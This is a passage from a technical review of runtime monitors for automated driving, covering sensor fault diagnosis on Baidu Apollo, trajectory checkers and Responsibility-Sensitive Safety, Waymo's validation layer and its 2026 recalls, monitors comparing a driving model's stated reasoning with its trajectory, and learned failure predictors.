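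Suppose each of the three detectors is wrong 5% of the time, d is 0.9 and a is 0.02. If both camera tests fail and the lidar–radar test passes, a camera fault is about 27 times as probable as no fault. If only the camera–radar test fails, no fault is about eight times as probable as either a camera fault or a radar fault alone. The factor graph would therefore classify the single failed test as a false alarm, whereas the deterministic version would have to select either the camera or the radar as faulty.

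This formula works poorly when detectors share an error. It assigns a test a higher probability of failing when both outputs are wrong than when only one is, but if two detectors miss the same pedestrian, their lists match and the test passes. The framework allows other formulas, and using known links between failures could partly correct this problem.

The learned version uses a graph neural network. Its nodes represent failure modes and test results, with links between those that belong to the same test. The nodes exchange numerical messages over several rounds, and then the network classifies each failure mode as active or inactive. It can learn relationships that nobody wrote down, but it needs labelled failures for training, and its outputs are harder to interpret.

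### When sensors ought to disagree

A forward-facing camera should not list a cyclist beside the rear wheel, even if a roof-mounted lidar does. Antonante and colleagues therefore compare two lists only where the sensors' fields of view overlap, and only within 5 metres of a drivable lane. Inside that area, their tests look for three kinds of disagreement:

- The lists contain different numbers of objects.
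- Two matched objects are more than 2.5 metres apart.
- Two matched objects have different classes.

The software matches the objects by choosing the pairing with the smallest total distance. The result can be misleading when errors cancel out. If the camera detector misses a pedestrian but adds a false object 10 metres away, the number of objects is still right, so the counting test passes. The software may then match the false object to the lidar's pedestrian and report a position error instead of a missed pedestrian and a false object.

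Sensors also record the scene at different times, so the monitor pairs the outputs closest in time. When it compares successive moments, it first moves each object along its estimated path. In their account of PerSyS, Antonante and colleagues suggest that a test can ignore an object if the camera detector lists it with low confidence and the lidar detector does not list it.

Each of these allowances reduces false alarms but leaves some errors unchecked. Outside the shared area, an object may be visible to only one sensor, and if that sensor's detector misses the object, no comparison can reveal the error.

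### Tests on Baidu Apollo

The 2023 experiments ran Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, in the LGSVL simulator. The researchers monitored the camera, lidar and radar detectors and the fusion module that combines their lists of detected objects. Each of the four modules' lists had three failure modes: missing or false objects, wrong positions, and wrong classes. Each module also had one failure mode of its own, which brought the total to 16, and the team checked them with 18 tests.

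The team staged ten scenes that were likely to cause errors in Apollo's outputs, rather than inserting errors directly. The scenes included a pedestrian hidden by a parked truck, an overturned lorry and two turkeys in the road, and the team varied the weather and time of day. The simulator supplied the true objects. Two simple baselines used the same tests. When a test failed, one baseline marked every failure mode in the test's scope as active, while the other marked only those of the module ranked less reliable in advance.

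| Method | Output failures identified correctly | Module failures identified correctly | Presence of any fault judged correctly | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 96.7% | 83.0% | 76.7% | 0.79 ms |
| Deterministic | 93.7% | 83.2% | 89.1% | 3.25 ms |
| Graph neural network (GraphSAGE) | 96.5% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 0.59 ms |
| Baseline with reliability ranking | 94.7% | 85.6% | 89.1% | 0.10 ms |
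| Baseline without ranking | 89.1% | 72.1% | 89.1% | 0.10 ms |

The factor graph was the best at identifying wrong outputs, but it beat the ranked baseline by only about 41 judgements out of 1,980. The ranked baseline was better at identifying faulty modules. Antonante and colleagues conclude that a simple baseline is enough for fault detection. The factor graph scored lower on detection mainly because of its judgements about modules. It scored 88.5% on outputs alone, almost the same as the baselines.

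These accuracy figures overstate how well faults are found, because most failure modes are inactive at any moment. In the scene with traffic cones, a factor graph that also used the previous moment was 90% accurate on outputs but found only 34% of the wrong ones. In the scene with the overturned lorry, it found 89% of the wrong outputs.

The way the data was split probably helped too. The team randomly assigned 1,650 samples to training, validation and test sets, so two samples taken 0.3 seconds apart could end up in different sets. About half the training samples contained a failure, a much higher share than in ordinary driving.

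The theoretical guarantees also depend on how reliably the tests detect faults. If a test failed whenever anything in its scope was wrong, the Apollo graph could locate any five faults. If a test might pass when everything in its scope was wrong, the number would drop to three. If a test might pass whenever anything in its scope was wrong, it would drop to zero. The deterministic method in the table used this last assumption, so it had no guarantee.

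### Would the alarms have prevented a crash?

The team then staged a new scene in which a deer crossed the road. The radar detected the deer but the camera detector did not, and the factor graph correctly identified the camera error 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 m/s just before impact and could have stopped in 1.4 seconds.

The alarm later stopped briefly. The deer had left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's, but the lidar detector missed it too, so the camera and lidar lists agreed and no test failed. The alarm returned when the radar picked up the deer again. The researchers suggest that a better test could account for the fact that an object probably still exists after it leaves a sensor's view.

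Over ten runs in different light and weather, the first alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision, with no false alarms. The researchers inferred that the car could have stopped, but they did not test this because the monitor was not connected to the brakes.

The PerSyS experiments recreated a 2020 crash in Taiwan in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit an overturned truck. The Apollo driving software crashed in 14 of 20 simulated runs with the truck in its lane. PerSyS compared lists of detected objects and raised a high-severity alarm when they disagreed about an object in the car's own lane, on average about four seconds before impact. The team says the alarms would have prevented nearly all the crashes.

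The published percentages do not quite establish that, because they appear to show what share of the serious alarms were correct rather than what share of the crashes had an alarm. The "correct critical" and "false critical" figures add up to 100% in each condition. In rain, 91.5% of the serious alarms were correct, and many of the false ones occurred because Apollo mistook patches of wet road for obstacles. Low-severity alarms without a collision were much more common, at 68% of cases in traffic.

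The PerSyS experiments included corrupting the car's satellite positioning for 0.1 to 0.4 seconds at a time. PerSyS detected a fault every time, but it identified the faulty modules in 46% of cases with comparisons over time and in none without them. The bad satellite position had also corrupted the car's combined position estimate, so there were two faults in a graph that could reliably locate only one.

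### A camera and a lidar on a model car

A monitor that compares only two detectors can find a disagreement but cannot use a majority vote to decide which one is wrong. In *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) built such a monitor for a one-eighth-scale model car. It calculates a safety zone from the car's speed and steering, then compares the two detectors' lists of objects in that zone by class, distance, width and height. If an object in one list has no match in the other after a time limit, the monitor reports an inconsistency. The time limit gives the slower detector time to detect the object, but it also delays genuine alarms.

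The team tested the monitor in three scenes with the car standing still. It correctly ignored a wooden pedestrian outside the zone that only the lidar detected. It reported an inconsistency when only the lidar detected the pedestrian inside the zone, and it accepted a traffic light that both detectors found. This shows that the monitor follows its rules, but three scenes with a stationary car are little evidence of how it would perform on a road.

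The monitor treats two empty lists as consistent, so it cannot flag an object that both detectors miss. The detectors are also less independent than their names suggest, because both use a small version of the YOLO object detector and the distances appear to come from the same lidar data. An error in that data could shift both estimates of an object's position by the same amount and leave the comparison unchanged.

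### General Motors' world-model reference

If a detector were compared with a trusted reference, any disagreement would indicate an error in the detector. Hu's *Fault Diagnosis for the Perception Software in Highly Automated Vehicles* describes a General Motors method that takes its reference from a world model, a digital record of the class, size, position and orientation of nearby objects. The world model could, in principle, combine a detailed map, earlier drives and reports from other vehicles.

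The software first works out where each recorded object should be relative to the car. It then projects the eight corners of the object's three-dimensional box into the camera image and draws a rectangle around them. For each expected object j, the score c_j is the overlap between this rectangle and the best matching detection, multiplied by a value for how well the classes agree. A car labelled as a truck gets 0.9, for example. The false negative rate for a frame with J expected objects is

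FN = (1 / J) · Σ (1 − c_j)

In one frame, the world model placed five objects in the camera's view, but the detector found only one, a car. The detector's rectangle around the car was slightly misaligned, so it scored 0.7345. The four missed objects each add 1 and the car adds 0.2655, so the false negative rate (FN) is 4.2655 / 5, or about 0.85. The false positive rate averages the same kind of error over the detections. It was 0.27 only because the rectangle was misaligned, since the detector reported no false objects.

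The method also separates wrong detections from other faults. It first checks whether the network is running late, receiving blank data or receiving the same frame repeatedly. If the data is blank or frozen, it does not judge the detections. Hu tested this by inserting a blank frame, a run of frozen frames and a delay, and the software identified each fault correctly.

The test used only 50 frames, and Hu built the world model from labels for those same frames. A car on the road would need a live world model, whose errors would look like detector errors. If the model did not yet include a newly parked van, the monitor would count a correct detection of the van as false. The detector also could not have avoided some of the "corner cases" in the test. In one frame it missed traffic signs, but its training dataset has no class for them.

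### Using other vehicles and roadside sensors

Reports from other road users could provide a live reference for checking a vehicle's perception. In *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring*, Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues propose a monitor that collects object lists from nearby vehicles and roadside sensors through standard radio messages. Pedestrians and cyclists could share their positions through their phones. The monitor would merge these reports into a common model of the road and compare each vehicle's list with that model. A car that had missed a pedestrian could then hand control to its fallback, even if the pedestrian was hidden from all its own sensors.

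This is a concept, and the team proposes to evaluate it in a simulator by deleting detected objects from the messages.

Delay is one obstacle. A car travelling at 14 m/s moves 4.2 metres in 0.3 seconds, so a report with that delay would fail the 2.5-metre position test from the Apollo experiments. The monitor can correct most of this error by moving the reported car forward at its last known speed. Even if the car had begun braking at 6 m/s², the remaining error would be about 0.3 metres. But no correction can add to the report a pedestrian who stepped out after the sender recorded the scene.

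The monitor also has to estimate how reliable each sender is. If a vehicle's estimate of its own heading is wrong, every object it reports will be out of place. A faulty or malicious sender could report a pedestrian who does not exist. Reports from several senders help, but the majority rule still applies, and vehicles with the same detector may all make the same mistake. The monitor should also leave the tested vehicle's list out of the common model, or the vehicle's output would partly be checked against itself.

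Castelino and colleagues discuss running the monitor on roadside or cloud computers so it does not compete with the car's software for processing power. It would receive only what the car transmits, and its alarm would have to reach the car by radio in time to be useful. They suggest keeping urgent checks, such as sensor health, on board and using the outside monitor for errors the car cannot easily find alone. On an empty rural road, there may be no other sensor within range.

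## Checking a planned trajectory before it is driven

A planner can receive a correct list of objects and still propose a path that clips a kerb or follows the car ahead too closely. Many designs therefore test each trajectory while software can still reject it before the car begins to follow it.

### A complex proposer and a simple checker

Usually, a complex planner proposes a trajectory and a simpler checker decides whether the car may drive it. The idea comes from the Simplex architecture, which control engineers developed in the 1990s to upgrade software in running systems. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes Simplex as a high-performance controller combined with a verified baseline controller that takes over when safety conditions are under threat.

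A checker can be simpler than a planner because testing a path is easier than finding a good one. The planner has to balance progress, comfort and courtesy across a huge number of possible paths, while the checker tests one path against a few pass-or-fail conditions. If the checker is a few hundred lines of arithmetic, engineers can review all of it, which nobody can do with a large neural network.

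In each cycle, the checker can accept the trajectory, reject it and switch to a fallback, or modify it, for example by lowering the speed along the same path. It has to reject a bad plan while a safe alternative still exists. A car travelling at 14 m/s (50 km/h) that can brake at 5 m/s² needs about 20 metres to stop. If the car is heading towards a wall and the checker examines only the first second of each plan, it won't detect the collision until the wall is 14 metres away, which is too late to stop.

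One remedy is to store a checked stopping manoeuvre with every accepted plan. The checker accepts a new plan only if the car could still stop safely after driving the first part of the plan. If the next plan fails, the car carries out the stored stop.

### What the checker tests

Vehicle dynamics are the easiest test, because they depend on the car and the road surface rather than on other people. Tyres can supply only a limited total of cornering and braking force:

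√(a_lat² + a_long²) ≤ μ · g, where a_lat = v² / R

Here v is the speed, R the radius of the bend, a_long the braking or acceleration, μ the friction coefficient and g gravity. A car taking a 20-metre bend at 10 m/s needs 5 m/s² of sideways acceleration. If it also brakes at 4 m/s², the total is 6.4 m/s², which is within the dry-road limit of about 7.8 m/s². On a wet road with μ at 0.5, the limit is 4.9 m/s², and taking the bend exceeds it even without braking. The checker needs an estimate of μ to detect this, and that estimate can be badly wrong on black ice. The checker also confirms that the plan starts from the car's actual position, speed and steering angle.

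The collision test compares the car's planned outline with the predicted outline of each road user at the same future times. Suppose a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right of the centre of the planned path, walking towards the path at 1.4 m/s. A car 2 metres wide, travelling at 10 m/s, will reach her in two seconds. If the predictor forecasts that she will keep walking, she will then be 0.2 metres from the centre of the path, so the checker rejects the plan. If it forecasts that she will stop immediately, the car would pass 2 metres from her, so the checker accepts the same plan.

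A more cautious checker tests the planned trajectory against every place a pedestrian could reach, rather than relying on a single prediction. If she can move at up to 2 m/s, she could be anywhere within 4 metres of her current position after two seconds. This protects against a wrong prediction, but the car would have to slow for almost everyone walking on the pavement beside it.

The checker can also miss a collision if the moments it tests are too far apart. At 20 m/s, a car travels 10 metres in half a second. If the car is 4.5 metres long, testing its outline every half second leaves gaps of 5.5 metres, and a pedestrian could be standing in one of them. The checker should therefore test the whole area that the car sweeps through.

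To check whether the car stays within the road boundary, the checker has to track the car's corners as well as its centre. A car 4.8 metres long and 1.9 metres wide has 0.8 metres to spare on each side when it drives straight along the middle of a 3.5-metre lane. If the car is angled 10 degrees to the lane with its centre still in the middle, one front corner is 1.35 metres from the centre line and only 0.4 metres remain on that side. The boundary may come from a stored map, which can show a lane as open after workers have closed it.

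Some traffic rules can be checked with a simple comparison, such as a speed limit or a stop line at a red light. Others conflict, as when a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the car may have to cross a solid line to get past. Engineers handle this by ranking the rules or assigning a penalty to each violation, and a wrong ranking can make the car break the more important rule.

The last common test compares the new plan with the previous one. At ten plans a second, a six-second plan overlaps its predecessor for 5.9 seconds, so the software can measure the distance between the car's two planned positions at the same future moment. Suppose successive plans alternate between passing a fallen branch on the left and on the right. Each path is free of collisions, but a car that follows each plan for a tenth of a second drives toward the branch. A sudden change is right when a pedestrian steps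 out, so the checker should tolerate new plans that only add braking. The test can't detect a mistake that the planner repeats in every plan.

The collision test also inherits every error in the object list, since a path through an undetected pedestrian looks clear.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is the best-known set of formal rules for such a checker. Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver assistance systems, published it in 2017. Its rule for following another car gives a minimum distance:

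d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f)

The formula assumes that the front car, travelling at speed v_f, suddenly brakes at up to b_f. The rear car, travelling at speed v_r, takes ρ seconds to respond, during which it may still be accelerating at a rate a, and then brakes at b_r or harder. If the result is negative, the minimum following distance is zero.

For example, two cars might be travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), one behind the other. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 55.1 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 25 metres. The minimum distance between them is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or 40.4 metres.

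Suppose the perception system overestimates the front car's speed as 23 m/s. The formula then gives that car a stopping distance of 33.1 metres, and the minimum gap falls to 32.3 metres. A planner could shorten the gap by 8 metres and still pass the check. If the front car then braked at 8 m/s², the rear car would hit it at about 8 m/s (29 km/h) under the formula's own assumptions. Underestimating the speed is safer, but a reading of 17 m/s would raise the minimum gap to 47.3 metres and make the rear car brake unnecessarily.

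If the detector misses the front car entirely, there is no v_f to enter, and the rule sets no limit at all.

The assumed braking rates affect the minimum gap more than the misread speed does. If the checker could assume that the rear car would brake at 8 m/s², the minimum would be only 12.8 metres. The cautious value of 4 m/s² gives a gap of about two seconds, which other drivers will keep moving into in dense traffic. Each time they do, the checker has to require more space. The braking rate assumed for the front car can also be too low, because a car that hits a stationary lorry stops much faster than its brakes would allow.

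RSS also has rules for sideways distance, right of way and places where the view is blocked. In 2019 Nvidia, which sells computers and software for automated driving, published a related method called the Safety Force Field. It calculates the space each road user would sweep through while braking to a stop and requires the car to act before those spaces overlap. Because both companies published their mathematics, an outsider who has a recording of the gap between two vehicles and their speeds can calculate what either method would have required, but not what a particular car's software did.

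### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo has described its trajectory checker publicly but has not published the checker's rules or thresholds. In its December 2025 post on demonstrably safe AI, Waymo described a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that verifies the trajectories from its generative model. In its August 2026 post, Waymo said the layer tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision.

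The same post calls this layer "AI-based" and says it uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. This design departs from the original argument for Simplex, that engineers can trust the checker because it is simple enough to verify. A learned checker needs testing on large amounts of data, much like the planner it supervises.

Fixed equations can't interpret an unusual scene. Waymo's example is a burning vehicle on the road ahead, where the lanes may be physically clear but the right response may be to turn around. In Waymo's system, a vision-language model can provide a hint to do so. The company considers such models too slow for real-time control, so a faster part of the system handles immediate reactions.

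The layer's independence is harder to judge. According to the December post, two encoders, one for fused sensor data and one for complex scenes, feed a shared decoder. The decoder predicts how other road users will behave, generates the car's trajectories and produces "signals for trajectory validation". The check therefore seems to rely partly on evidence from the model that proposed the trajectory. If the sensor encoder misses a cyclist, the decoder might produce both a trajectory through the cyclist and a signal that the way is clear.

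A separate layer can still catch many planning errors. If the model detects the cyclist correctly but proposes a path that hits her, a check against her position would expose the mistake. The layer would be a much stronger check on perception if it also had its own access to lidar or radar data, but it is unclear from the posts whether it does.

After each drive, a Waymo system called the Critic analyses recordings for poor driving. In its August post, Waymo says that without a robust Critic, the software risks "grading its own homework". Yet in its December post, it says the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all come from the same foundation model. Waymo adapts that model separately to each job, but a blind spot in the original could survive in all three.

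### Does the trajectory match the stated reasoning?

Some new driving models write a short explanation before they produce a trajectory, so a checker can also compare the two. One is Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5, an open vision-language-action model with 10 billion parameters. It takes in camera images, the car's recent motion and a text instruction, writes a sentence such as "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead", and then outputs a trajectory for the next 6.4 seconds.

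Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, tested whether that sentence could serve as a specification for the trajectory. They collected 150 pairs of explanations and trajectories by running Alpamayo 1.5 in simulated scenes that Nvidia had reconstructed from real drives. They first judged each explanation without looking at its trajectory. To count as reliable, an explanation had to describe the scene accurately, propose a safe manoeuvre and give a reason that supported the manoeuvre.

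Only 100 of the 150 explanations passed. Of the 50 that failed, 43 described something the images did not support, such as a "lead vehicle" that was in the next lane. When the model was following another car, 40 of 52 explanations were reliable, compared with 16 of 42 for explanations involving lane changes. The team chose scenes for variety, so these rates do not predict how often the model would be wrong in ordinary driving.

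Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match the trajectory. For example, the explanation might describe a full stop when the trajectory only slows the vehicle. Seven of the 26 mismatched trajectories were unsafe (27%), compared with two of the 74 that matched (3%).

Mismatches between a model's stated plan and its trajectory can be hard to detect automatically, partly because a curved lane can make a matching trajectory look wrong. In one scene, the model wrote that it would nudge left around a trash bin, and its trajectory did move left within the lane, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. Because the lane curved right, however, the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading.

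Yu and colleagues built three monitors. The first uses fixed rules to convert the explanation and the trajectory into action labels, then checks that the labels match. The second gives the explanation and the trajectory's coordinates to a judge, usually a language model, which scores their agreement from 1 to 5 and triggers an alarm at 1 or 2. The third, a lane-aware monitor, also gives the judge the car's position relative to the lane at each point. The table includes results with two judges, the small open model Qwen3.5-4B and the large commercial model Claude Opus 5.5. It also includes two monitors that don't use the explanation. One raises an alarm if another road user is within the area the car could reach in two seconds, and the other is SelfOracle, the image reconstruction monitor.

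| Monitor | Mismatches flagged (of 26) | Matching plans flagged (of 74) | Unsafe plans flagged (of 9) | Safe plans flagged (of 91) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 9 | 13 | 2 | 20 |
| Coordinates only, Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | 5 | 28 |
| Lane-aware, Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 7 | 32 |
| Lane-aware, Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 7 | 18 |
| Two-second distance test | – | – | 4 | 33 |
| SelfOracle, better version | – | – | 3 | 16 |

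Every judge the team tried did better when given lane positions, and the small model with them outperformed the large model without them. The best monitor still raised 18 alarms on safe plans and seven on unsafe ones. More accurate judging would not remove most of the false alarms, because many mismatches are harmless. A monitor that reproduced the researchers' labels exactly would have flagged 19 safe plans.

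There were only nine unsafe plans, so the team collected 15 more from hazardous or unusual scenes. Depending on the judge, the lane-aware monitor flagged between 7 and 10 of these, about the same as the monitor without lane positions. The advantage of adding lane positions is therefore less certain for unsafe plans, which are the most important to catch.

Yu and colleagues removed the unreliable explanations by hand before they measured the monitors, which nobody could do in a moving car. If the model mistakes a blocked lane for an open one, generates an explanation that it will keep to the lane, and plans a trajectory that does so, the explanation and the trajectory agree despite the error. The researchers also have no response time for the best configuration because they ran it through a batch service that doesn't report one.

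The written reasoning may also have no bearing on the decision, since language models can produce a plausible explanation after the fact. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which altering the reasoning changed the actions of Alpamayo 1.5 but not those of another driving model, ORION. A mismatch between reasoning and action therefore means much less in a model like ORION.

### Checking whether the car can complete its trip

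A trajectory can avoid every collision and still take the car somewhere it should not go. Tsai and Hariri call this a mission-level failure. In their framework, a mission consists of checkpoints the car must visit, a goal, restricted regions and a fuel limit.

One monitor takes each command from the planner and simulates the next few steps. At every step, it checks safety using the distance to other vehicles, the time to collision and the margin to the edge of the road, and it checks whether the vehicle can still complete the mission. If any predicted step fails, the monitor rejects the command, and the vehicle slows and keeps to its lane.

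The researchers inserted faulty commands into a simple motorway simulator. Some made the vehicle skip a checkpoint or enter a restricted region, and others used up so much of the budget that the vehicle could no longer complete its mission. They tested each method on the same 108 runs.

| Method | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Restricted-region violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 0% | 31% |
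| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Mission rules, present state only | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Mission rules with prediction | 73% | 59% | 15% |

The result for Simplex is zero because that version was designed without information about checkpoints or restricted regions. In the third row, checking the mission rules against the present state detected 41% of the faults but did not raise the completion rate, because the alarms often came after the mission was already in trouble.

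Prediction length made a similar difference. With one step of look-ahead, the predictive monitor completed 52% of missions and used the fallback about 17 times per run. With four steps, it completed 72% and used the fallback about five times per run. In runs without faults, the four-step monitor rejected 8% of acceptable commands. That rate rose to 11% with six steps and dropped to 2% with eight. This irregular pattern suggests that the sample was small.

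Tsai and Hariri also analysed 30 failed missions. The fallback started in all of them but could not save the mission, often because of dense traffic. In nine, the monitor detected the mission fault late or not at all. Rejecting a bad command is of limited use if the only alternative is to slow down in the same lane.

The result supports checking trajectories for more than collisions, but the monitor's task was easier than it would be on a road. The researchers inserted the kinds of fault that the monitor tests for, and the simulator supplied the restricted regions. A real car would have to identify those regions itself, for example by recognizing that a row of cones makes a lane restricted.

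### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026), citing local coverage, reports that the car ended up in Salado Creek and that crews recovered it four days later. Another empty Waymo had needed rescue from high water in the city on 4 April.

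In the 20 April case, the perception system worked at least in part. The defect, which covered 3,791 vehicles, was that on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" for standing water. A conventional collision test helps little here because water lies flat within the lane and isn't another road user, and a slower approach rates as safer on every measure of speed and distance. A rule against entering water would need an estimate of depth to keep the car from stopping for puddles, but depth is hard to estimate from the surface alone.

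As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving where and when faster roads had a higher risk of flooding. The company was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May.

A second recall concerned cars that drove into closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases. In Phoenix, on 11 and 19 April, six cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes under construction by driving between the cones that closed them off. A collision test treats each cone as a small obstacle, so it passes a path that runs between two cones without touching either.

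Waymo gave two reasons why its vehicles entered freeway construction zones, which could apply separately or together. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, so a rule against entering it could not take effect. It also sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, in which case a rule that engineers had ranked too high could override the one about construction zones.

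Waymo's remedy changed the car's recognition and priorities, and made the car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered one. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June all its vehicles capable of driverless operation had the new software.

The problem returned between 1 October and 6 November, when eight cars entered closed freeway lanes, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report based on Carscoops' coverage of the recall filings. On 6 November, Waymo restricted where its cars could operate, but three more drove into a coned-off work area on 9 November.

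California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. The DMV's emailed statement, quoted in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), cites "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" despite earlier corrective action. It describes three Waymos that entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, probably the three from 9 November.

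In the DMV's other example, which involved no cones, a Waymo on Highway 280 tried to pass Highway Patrol officers who were holding back traffic behind them. The road ahead of a patrol car is empty during such a traffic break, so a checker that tests only for collisions could approve a path around the car.

The order bars Waymo from operating or testing on California freeways until it shows that it can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The newspaper's analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, so the order reflects a specific weakness rather than a general decline in safety. Waymo also suspended freeway service in its other US markets. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* adds that the company may still test on freeways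 outside California with human safety drivers.

Waymo filed two further recalls on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the number of vehicles as 4,488. According to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the company reported no collisions or injuries in the freeway cases and was still working on a permanent remedy. The trajectories were therefore free of collisions both as planned and as driven, but they were still wrong because workers in a closed lane do not expect traffic at freeway speed.

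The flood report and the freeway construction report, which Waymo filed in July, do not mention the company's validation layer. They do not show whether the layer accepted these trajectories, had no rule that applied to them, or flagged them but was overridden by another part of the system.

The recall for directed traffic followed a collision in May. According to Tiền Phong, the car recognised a police officer's signal to stop and waited at the line. Crossing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. When the intersection ahead looked clear, the car drove off without a signal to go and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. Waymo found that its software had not kept following the officer's instruction while he was out of sight. The company completed an update on 6 November.

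A similar weakness appeared earlier around school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said that some of its cars had stopped for a school bus and then driven on before the bus turned off its flashing lights or retracted its stop arm. NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026, and The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

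A checker that examines only the present scene can't enforce either instruction once the officer or the stop arm is out of view. The rule has to persist over time, which temporal logic can express with the operator U, for "until":

G ( stop signal → (stationary U release signal) )

After an officer signals the car to stop, it must remain stationary until it receives a signal to go. The software therefore has to store the instruction even when the sensors no longer detect the officer. Engineers also have to decide what happens if the officer walks away without releasing the car, because under this rule it would wait indefinitely.

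## Models trained to predict failures

A failure predictor is a second, usually much smaller, model that estimates whether a driving model is wrong in the current frame. It learns from the driving model's past mistakes, whereas a rule about stop lines or traffic cones helps only if an engineer thought to write it.

### Turning past errors into labels

Engineers first freeze the driving model, so that its behaviour no longer changes, and run it on recorded drives for which they know the correct answers. They measure its error eᵢ on each frame i and mark the frame as a failure if the error exceeds a limit τ:

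yᵢ = 1 if eᵢ > τ, otherwise 0

They then train the predictor to output a failure score p between 0 and 1, using only information that would be available in a moving car. Training reduces the average of this loss:

−w · y · log p − (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

The weight w compensates for the rarity of failures. If 8% of frames are failures, setting w to 11.5 gives failures and successes equal influence. The weight also inflates p, so engineers treat p as a risk score rather than a probability and choose an alarm threshold separately.

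Like other monitors, the predictor can read the driving model's internal activations or its outputs. It can also use the vehicle's state (such as speed and steering) or messages from several modules. If a monitor reads activations, engineers have to adapt it to each new network.

Labels can also come from drivers. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* cites two monitors by Kuhn and colleagues that predict disengagements, the moments when automated driving ends and a human takes control. The first (2020) uses the vehicle's state and the number of detected objects, and the second (2021) uses the sequence of planned trajectories. Neither uses the driving software's internal states. Training on takeovers means nobody has to annotate the images. But some takeovers are unnecessary, so the predictor learns to predict takeovers caused by the driver's caution as well as those caused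 by the software's mistakes.

### Predicting when an object detector will do badly

Yatbaz and colleagues describe a monitor that uses activations from a detector's backbone, the layers that turn an image into features. A small network takes the mean, maximum and standard deviation of these activations and predicts whether the detector's mean average precision (mAP), a combined measure of missed, false and misplaced objects, is adequate for the image. A later version uses several frames at once.

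A single score per image can obscure a dangerous error, since a detector that finds nine parked cars and misses one pedestrian may still have a high mAP. Other monitors therefore detect missed objects directly. One uses backbone activations to detect when a detector has missed a traffic sign. Another uses only the camera image and learns what commonly missed objects look like. It works with any detector but is nearly as complex as one.

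MetaDetect uses the detector's outputs to predict whether each reported box overlaps a real object by more than a set amount. It cannot flag a missed pedestrian, but for reported boxes it is an output-only baseline that an activation-based monitor should outperform. Yatbaz and colleagues compare these designs by properties such as cost and ease of installation, not by accuracy on a common test, so their review does not show whether reading activations is worth the extra effort.

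### What internal features add

The audit, a preprint from September 2026, tests this directly on two driving models. The first is LaneSegNet, which maps nearby lanes using seven cameras. The researchers matched each predicted lane to a real one and measured the Chamfer distance between them. This is the average distance from points on each line to the nearest points on the other. A frame counted as a failure if its matched lanes were off by more than 0.5 metres on average.

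One monitor received 576 numbers that summarised LaneSegNet's internal features. A second received 167 numbers calculated from the predicted lanes, such as their confidence, length, curvature and width consistency. A third received both sets.

The other driving model is VAD, an end-to-end planner. Its internal monitor took as input the 512 features that VAD uses for planning. The comparison monitor took only 24 numbers, which encoded the driving command (such as "turn left"), the vehicle's state, and the six points of the planned trajectory. In the main test, a frame counted as a failure if the planned path was on average more than 2 metres from the path the human driver took over the next three seconds. The table gives the AUROC for this and other definitions of failure.

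| Failure to predict | Internal features | Outputs, plus state and command for VAD | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneSegNet: lanes off by over 0.5 m | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| VAD: plan over 2 m from the driver's path | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| VAD: over 1 m too far to one side after 3 s | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| VAD: final heading off by over 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| VAD: passes within 1 m of a road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |
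| VAD: touches the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

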